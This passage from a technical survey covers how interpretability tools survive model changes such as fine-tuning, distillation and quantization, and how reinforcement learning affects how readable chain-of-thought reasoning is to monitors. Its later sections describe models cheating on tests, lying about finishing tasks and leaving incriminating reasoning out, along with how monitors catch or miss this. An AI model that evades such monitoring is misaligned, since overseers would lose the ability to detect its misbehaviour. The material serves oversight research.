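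Explained variance can also remain high in a model that hardly works. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 after Wanda pruning had removed half the model's weights. Unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, while perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Accurate reconstruction of activations may therefore be weak evidence that the model still uses the SAE's features as before.

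### Using a base model's dictionary on a chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model usually still works after the model is fine-tuned. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations in a middle layer of a chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained. According to Tsatsos, an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. For a small Qwen chat model, the base SAE also worked about as well as the chat SAE.

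A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model failed on the chat model for the first version of Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. That difference might serve as a simple warning sign, because anyone with both sets of weights can measure it before running an SAE. But one failure is not enough to show how large a difference is too large.

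In a later Gemma model, by contrast, a dictionary trained on the base version worked almost equally well on the chat version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised loss considerably in both versions, by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

A dictionary that works on most text can still fail on particular tokens. In Kissane and colleagues' tests, dictionaries trained on base models could not reconstruct a few unusually large activations in the chat models, such as those at the start-of-text token. These activations were less than 1% of the total, but the errors spread to later computations, so the researchers excluded these activations from much of the analysis. How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies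 Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked words. Dictionaries trained on its base and instruction-tuned versions worked about equally well on the tuned model except at the deepest layer.

### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than the change of model. These figures measure reconstruction, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the same features fire on the same text.

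Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. They call this difference in active features feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and does not need to create new ones.

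The low overlap probably exaggerates the drift. The SAE keeps only the 100 strongest features, so small changes in strength can change which features near the cutoff are kept. A useful control would add random noise as large as the difference between the two models and measure the overlap again.

A test of refusals in Gemma-2-2B gives stronger evidence of drift. Galichin and colleagues found the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, then combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from almost 100% to about 10%. When they chose the features from the base model's activations instead, only five features matched the first set, and about 70% of responses stayed safe.

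An old dictionary can therefore remain useful to an auditor even after its labels go out of date. For example, a feature might be labeled using the text that activates it in the base model. In the chat model, the same feature may fire on harmful requests and help produce refusals, which the old label doesn't mention. Checking the labels on the chat model takes much less work than training a new dictionary.

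The refusal result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning creates new features. The combined direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it left about three quarters of the true direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that remainder could be a feature the base dictionary lacks. A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models together, can look for such features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier crosscoder studies found concepts with no direction in the base model. But the paper also addresses artifacts caused by how crosscoders enforce sparsity, so an apparently new feature needs a separate check.

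### How much dictionaries vary

Two SAEs trained on the same model can differ substantially. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which only about 30% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts. If an auditor trained a new SAE on an updated model and 30% of its features matched the old one's, the different random starts alone could explain the mismatch, even if the update had changed nothing.

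The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full SAE's at both sizes, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the features are reproducible. In one moderately close match that the paper reports, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

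Massive activations make the problem worse for the features that seem most important. These activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the start of a text. They can put most of a layer's variance along a single direction. Many SAEs limit how many features can fire but not how strongly. They can rebuild this direction from several different combinations of features, and the combination differs between training runs.

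Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five of the ten models they tested, an average of 4% to 13% of the top 50 features had a match in a dictionary trained from another random start, compared with 46% to 62% of 50 features chosen at random. Leaving out the features that help rebuild the dominant direction raised the share of top features with a match to between 77.5% and 96%, without retraining.

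The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. If it contains a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained variance elsewhere ≈ total unexplained variance / (1 − w₁).

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance (w₁ = 0.97). An SAE that leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 0.4%/0.03 = 13% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. An update could badly disturb those directions while barely changing the total unexplained variance. Delisle and Tan found that for published Gemma 3 dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance is typically about twice as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall. Borobia and colleagues' low figures for Gemma 3 may therefore understate the error in the features an auditor wants to read.

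Massive activations probably don't explain Duan's Gemma results, because they affect Gemma-2 models much less, with 87% to 92% of the top 50 features matching between runs. Using a frozen dictionary also keeps differences between training runs out of the comparison. When Duan compared the original Pythia model with itself, every feature had a correlation of 1, and changing the sample of text moved the 6-bit survival rate by only about one percentage point.

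But the frozen dictionary is only one of many that SAE training could have produced. Another might contain more weak features, and so have a lower survival rate on the same quantized model. Duan used one dictionary for each model and layer, so the size of this effect is unknown, but repeating the test with several dictionaries would measure it. Studies that train new dictionaries can control for the same problem by training several on the unchanged model and counting only differences larger than those between them.

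## How distillation, fine-tuning and sparsity affect circuits

Mapping a circuit takes a lot of work, so auditors need to know when an old map still applies to a changed model. Fine-tuned models usually keep using the base model's circuits, though fine-tuning can add components to them. Distilled models tend to depend more on fewer components, and 4-bit quantization mostly weakens circuits without breaking them. Training a model with almost all its weights at zero makes circuits much smaller, but it takes far too much compute for large models.

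### Measuring how clear a circuit is

A circuit is clear if a few components are enough to perform the task, they faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour, and a search finds the same components after the model changes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define faithfulness using a performance measure m. A common choice for m is the logit difference, the amount by which the model's raw score for the correct token exceeds its score for a wrong one. To test a circuit C, they ablate everything outside it, using average activations. Then

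faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the result for the whole model and m(∅) the result with every component ablated. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the correct token leads by 4 in the whole model, by 3.6 with the circuit alone and by 0 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the other components still produce a lead of 1.2 with the circuit ablated, completeness is 1.2/4, or 0.3, so they can do part of the task without it. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) swaps them.

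The size of a circuit depends on how faithful the researcher requires it to be and on what counts as a component. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used neurons inside the MLPs as components instead of coordinates of the MLPs' outputs.

To check whether a circuit survives a change, an auditor can either test the old circuit on the new model, as with a frozen probe, or search the new model from scratch. The old circuit may still perform well even when a new search finds many more components.

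### What a distilled model keeps

Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, a six-layer student trained to match its outputs. The models had to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers ablated each model's components in turn and kept as its circuit those whose removal cut the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit alone retained about 80% of its model's logit difference, and ablating it made the model slightly prefer the wrong token.

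The student's circuit had fewer components than GPT-2's. It lacked an early attention head that GPT-2 uses to look back at previous numbers and repeated words. Distillation also removed an unhelpful MLP that pushed GPT-2 toward repeating the last number.

Two other GPT-2 MLPs, which compute the next number, seem to have merged into one in the student. The main directions of their activations had cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 with those of the student's MLP, which is weaker evidence than an ablation. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, point out that cosines between different networks aren't inherently meaningful, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary.

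Three kinds of attention head had the same function in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when Haskins and Adams ablated these heads. The figures in logits are each percentage multiplied by the model's original logit difference, which was 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2.

| Job of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
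| Moves them to the final position | 42% (2.5 logits) | 73% (2.7 logits) |
| Finds the last number, to be increased by one | 35% (2.1 logits) | 78% (2.9 logits) |

The student depended more on each head, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because the student's lead was smaller to begin with. Measured in logits, the second row shows hardly any change.

Haskins and Adams found the same pattern in pairs from the BERT and Llama families. Across the three pairs, ablating a component did 2.6 to 4 times as much damage on average in the student as in the teacher. Some increase is unsurprising, since DistilGPT2 has half as many components as GPT-2, and dividing the same total effect among them would double the average.

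A model that depends more on a few components is more fragile but not necessarily harder to audit. A student with fewer backup components has a smaller circuit to explain, and ablations give clearer results. However, an auditor could go wrong by assuming that the teacher's circuit diagram also describes the student.

### Scoring the match between teacher and student

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic alignment score. They match each teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar, and call this similarity S. Each component also gets an influence I, which is its ablation effect divided by the largest effect in the same model. The alignment score is the average over all matched pairs of

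S · (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|).

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.54.

GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on number sequences, and the score fell as the researchers added noise to DistilGPT2's activations. They found that a small performance gap doesn't guarantee a high score. BERT and DistilBERT performed more similarly than the GPT-2 pair but scored only 0.89.

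However, the score may be too lenient. It was 0.94 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on sequences of number words, even though GPT-2 can continue these sequences and DistilGPT2 cannot. It was still 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student. The scores are probably high because most components have little influence on any one task, so their influences agree automatically, and the average gives them as much weight as the important ones.

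### Distilling the circuit as well as the outputs

Wadhwa and colleagues trained student models to match the teacher's attention heads as well as its outputs. The teacher was a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the larger of the two students had 3 billion.

They measured how much accuracy changed when they ablated each head in the relevant circuits, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect. The training loss was

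L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over the pairs and λ sets the weight of the matching. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures whether two heads represent the same inputs as similar to each other. It ignores rotations, so it works even when the models use different coordinates.

One task was to remember which object was in which box. The other was to work out where a character believes an object is after someone has secretly moved it. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy, first for the whole model and then with every attention head outside the circuit ablated.

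| Training | Boxes: model / circuit | Beliefs: model / circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Outputs only, all weights | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.56 |
| Outputs only, circuit heads | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Outputs and matched heads | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Outputs and randomly paired heads | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| Teacher | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.76 |

Ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy on the boxes task by 0.06, but raised the circuit's accuracy by only 0.01. Most of the improvement therefore depended on heads outside the known circuit, and an auditor watching only that circuit would miss it.

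On this task, training only the circuit's heads was enough to fix the problem. The circuit then retained 97% of the model's accuracy, compared with 96% when training also matched the heads to the teacher's. Matching made the student more accurate, and on beliefs it also made the circuit as accurate as the whole model.

The method requires a known circuit and access to the teacher's internals. It also pairs heads by the size of their effects, so it could match two heads that have different functions.

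### Circuit reuse after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the box task in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". In the base model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads locate the description of Box F, others pass its position to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses that position to find the right object.

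The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. Here faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Old circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

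In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the circuit inherited from the base model was more accurate on its own than the entire base model, so fine-tuning had improved an existing circuit. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into the base model also improved its answers, mostly by giving it better information about the object's position.

However, when Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The original circuit still accounted for most of the behaviour, but a full explanation required more than twice as many heads. The head counts are less certain than the accuracies because the search has no natural stopping point. The researchers also treated every MLP as part of the circuit, so they couldn't have detected a change in which MLPs mattered.

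Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, also found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a small "wrapper" that made a capability seem to have changed, and a few steps of further training on a related task could bring the original back. In such cases, looking inside the model could reveal a capability that behavioural tests miss. But Prakash and colleagues note that these experiments used specially constructed transformers, which may not represent language models trained on ordinary text.

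More recent evidence covers full post-training, including reinforcement learning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting the activations of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes of answer, compared with at most 8% for random heads.

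Post-training did not create this circuit. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a post-trained model barely changed how often it followed hints. Yet fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta, Zhang and Jin swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints from before and after this stage, in six middle layers just below the lowest layer with a head that reads the hint. For suggested answers, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. An auditor could therefore find the same circuit after an update and miss that other layers now give it more influence.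 All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers.

Prompt format can also mislead auditors. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers that a hint could change. In that format, post-training seemed to increase hint-following in four models. In plain text, which base models can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

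### Refusal circuits depend on the training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The study used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLPs affected refusal most.

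In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head that worked against refusal dominated after ordinary fine-tuning. After training with reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 dominated, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, effects were fairly even across components after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but training with reasoning concentrated them in a few MLPs, some of which suppressed refusal. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under every method.

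These results may be compatible with those on circuit reuse. Base models can already track objects but have had little training in refusing requests. In almost every case, Nguyen and colleagues found that even the first layer affected refusal, which they take as a sign that models learn to represent harm during pretraining. Post-training may then connect this shared representation to refusal in different ways.

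Some of the differences are uncertain. The researchers tested how stable the component rankings were by recalculating them on random resamples of the prompts. In Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. When many components have similar effects, a slightly different set of prompts can reorder them, so two audits of the same Gemma model could list different components as the most important.

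The training data also differed. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. They also used a single random seed, so the study doesn't show how much refusal circuits vary between training runs.

### Circuits under quantization

Quantization can damage a circuit in two different ways. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts at different precisions, and checked the results in three other models. They used GPTQ rather than simple rounding. At 4 bits they found "signal degradation", in which the same computation runs with more noise, and at 2 bits "computation collapse", in which the components stop working.

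| Test | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | Usually still in the top five | In the thousands |
| Restoring the original early-layer activations at the subject's last token | Largely repairs the answer | Has almost no effect |
| Cosine between the new and original MLP outputs | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Repair without retraining | Recovers 64–81% of lost answers | Fails |

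All rows but the first cover facts that the model recalled at full precision but not at 4 bits. For these facts, the 4-bit model still depended on the same token positions and layers as the original. To repair it, Zhou and colleagues kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision and amplified the model's most confident intermediate prediction by a factor chosen for each model. Among facts that the 4-bit model still recalled, quantizing only the first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42%.

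Signal degradation matters more for auditing than collapse does, because developers would notice a collapse from the model's ruined output. When the signal degrades, a circuit found at full precision will probably be in the same place at 4 bits, but with a weaker signal. This fits Duan's finding that moderate rounding blurs many SAE features without destroying them. Zhou and colleagues only tested circuits for recalling simple facts, so longer computations might degrade more.

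Circuit and feature measures can also rank compression methods differently. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compressed the image-processing parts of two models that answer questions about pictures. In the smaller model, BLIP-VQA, the importance ranking of the top 25 components had a correlation of 0.69 with the original ranking after Wanda pruning and 0.51 after 4-bit quantization, so pruning preserved the circuit better by this measure. But the features that the original and compressed models shared had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 after pruning, compared with 0.69 after quantization.

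An auditor who used only one of these measures could choose the wrong compression method for the tool they planned to reuse. But the feature results are less reliable, because the researchers trained dictionaries with thousands of features on only about 470 samples (70% of 672).

### How other components hide the damage

A model's output can look healthy when a circuit is damaged, because other components compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Retrieval heads raise the score of the correct name, "Mary", and later copy-suppression heads partly lower it again. If the retrieval heads weaken, the suppression heads subtract less, and other components may contribute more. The researchers calculated

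harm to the output = loss from the damaged heads − repair by the rest of the model.

Quantizing ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits reduced their support for the correct name by 1.70 logits, but the final logit difference fell by only 0.54. The experiment used a deliberately miscalibrated quantizer, so normal quantization would probably do less damage.

Larger models compensated less for ablation. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of support, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. On this task, circuit damage is therefore less likely to show up in the output scores of small models. Compensation can also cause a circuit search to miss an important head, because ablating that head may have little effect if other components take over.

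### Training with sparse weights

Developers could instead train models to have simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every AdamW update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

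Gao and colleagues compared circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss and counted its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

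Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is good evidence for their explanation of the circuit, because they had not used these errors to find it.

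Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser produces simpler circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They suggest using it to study smaller models, or training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow task such as refusal.

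### Interpreting one weight at a time

A small circuit shows what its weights do on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across a model's whole training distribution. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

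The researchers checked each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. On new text, rules reliably passed this test for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

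In the dense models, rules passed for 12% to 13% of the weights when tested on the text used to write them. Most of those rules failed on new text, so their earlier success was accidental.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation. Some may have had a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules depended on a few neighbouring tokens. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

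Sparse circuits may also fail to describe the model's real computation. Drori, whose 2026 post is the source of the second sparse model, warns in the post's title that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing components with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require stricter interventions.

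### Dense models may already have sparse circuits

Arora and colleagues argue that circuits in ordinary models are smaller than researchers had believed. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Building circuits from neurons inside the MLPs closed much of the size gap with circuits made of SAE features. They closed the rest with RelP, a method that estimates each neuron's effect more accurately from a single backward pass. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons was then nearly perfectly faithful and complete.

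This result doesn't cancel the advantage of sparse training. Gao and colleagues had already counted neurons inside the MLPs of their dense models, so the choice of component can't explain the 16-fold difference, though a better search method might reduce it. The two studies' circuit sizes aren't directly comparable, because Arora and colleagues counted MLP neurons while Gao and colleagues counted connections throughout the model, including those in attention.

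A small circuit may also be hard to understand, since few neurons in dense models have simple descriptions. But in a harder task, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons with recognizable roles, such as linking a city to its state when the model has to name the state's capital.

Their method needs no special training, so researchers could use it to test routine choices that these studies leave open. For example, they could measure circuits for the same tasks in models trained with different amounts of weight decay.

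## How reinforcement learning affects the readability of written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can change a model's chain of thought even when the reward depends only on the final answer. In two large training runs at OpenAI, it did not make the reasoning clearly harder to monitor. However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a newer model was less monitorable. In a separate experiment, a penalty for long reasoning made the reasoning less readable. Two studies from October 2026 show that further training can also make reasoning easier to monitor.

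### Monitorability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer. Monitorability is a more practical goal. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating.

A reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful, or the reverse. If a model writes that it will overwrite a failing test but leaves out why it gave up on an honest solution, the trace is incomplete, but a monitor can still predict the cheating. A faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

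Reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model has to write it out to complete the task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete account of its thinking, but argues that a model can do only limited step-by-step thinking about a topic without writing about it. When Anthropic replaced the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model with a paraphrase, the model did just as well on mathematics problems. This suggests that the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a hidden pattern in them.

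Simple misbehaviour may require no written reasoning. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, the model's tools fail and it can misbehave just by lying about having finished the task. Some of the reasoning traces from this test gave the monitor no evidence of the lie.

### Three kinds of evaluation

To score a monitor, researchers need to establish what the model did without relying on its reasoning. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

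- **Intervention evaluations** add something to the prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the researchers might add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then chooses D more often, a monitor should find signs of that influence in the reasoning.
- **Process evaluations** use problems with only a few known solution methods. One problem gives the distance a muon travels and its lifetime, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three valid methods, so when the model answers correctly, a monitor should find one of them in the reasoning.
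- **Outcome-property evaluations** test for something that researchers can check in the result. If a model passes the tests in an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

The score is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that flags a random share p of traces scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

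This score allows a fair comparison between checkpoints that misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor has true-positive and true-negative rates of 99%. If half the traces involve cheating, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% involve cheating, half its alarms are correct. Its score is 0.98 in both cases.

Process evaluations use only the true-positive rate. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to use a valid method, because it may have made an arithmetic mistake.

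### Which answers did the hint cause?

Intervention evaluations are harder to score because researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model chooses the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must therefore have caused at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues divide the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by this figure, with a maximum of 1. If the monitor flags 60%, its adjusted true-positive rate is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85.

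Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the 85% detection rate is an upper bound, because it assumes that every flag landed on an answer that the hint caused. In the worst case, the monitor flagged every answer that the hint didn't cause (29%). Its remaining flags would then cover only 31 percentage points of the 71% that the hint did cause, a detection rate of 43%.

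The two bounds are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Open-ended questions therefore work better than multiple-choice ones, where a model often picks the hinted option by chance.

### Two large training runs

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during the reinforcement learning of early versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The average score rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. The score mostly rose and fell with the number of tokens the models used for reasoning.

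An early rise in readability makes sense because reinforcement learning favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer. If the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself, leaving out useful steps won't increase the model's reward.

However, the average hides declines in o3's score on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two of these tests added hints to science or mathematics questions, and the score probably fell because o3 came to reason more briefly on those questions. The third tested whether the model would deliberately underperform. By the end of training it hardly did so, so the score mostly measured noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released a filter that makes the score more robust in such cases.

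Two runs are not enough to show what happens with more reinforcement learning, and newer evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, scores were significantly lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

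Reinforcement learning may not be the cause either. OpenAI changed several stages of Astra's training to improve its behaviour, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare checkpoints from that stage of Astra's training, as Guan and colleagues did for the older models.

### Smaller models that reason for longer

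Guan and colleagues ran the same models at different reasoning-effort settings and found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Because the weights stay the same across settings, this is better evidence for the effect of length than a comparison between checkpoints.

Model size also matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment on a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. OpenAI trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several effort settings. This allowed it to compare the monitorability of models with equal scores on standard benchmarks.

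At equal capability, a smaller model reasoning at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one reasoning briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out more in its activations without writing it down. For example, a small model might have to write out every step of a multiplication that a large one can do without writing out the steps.

Matching a large model's accuracy with a small model takes extra computation. If the small model needs a tenth as much computation per token but writes 20 times as many tokens, it uses twice as much in total, and users may wait longer for an answer. A developer could instead use that computation to let the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that this gave slightly better capability but much lower monitorability, and it calls the capability given up by choosing the small model a "monitorability tax".

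The size of this tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

Model size may affect auditing tools in opposite ways. Wu and Wei found that larger models are easier to read with newly trained probes, whereas OpenAI's results suggest that larger models write out less of their reasoning. An auditor who relies on either probes or written reasoning could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

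Asking follow-up questions is another way to get more reasoning from a model. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote before replying to them. This raised monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less. A developer can save the questions for cases that look suspicious, so this may take less compute than making the model reason at length every time.

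### Length penalties

Developers sometimes penalize long reasoning during reinforcement learning because extra tokens cost money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects readability by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty for 200 steps.

Another language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so ratings of 3 and 4 give √12, or about 3.46.

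| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The readability score fell on all three tests, although the model had trained only on science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by only 8%. Much of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for following the argument. But the score was still falling when training stopped, and it doesn't measure how much misbehaviour a monitor would miss.

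### Graders that see the reasoning

If a grader can see a model's reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a high reward. Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid this, but both have let it happen by accident.

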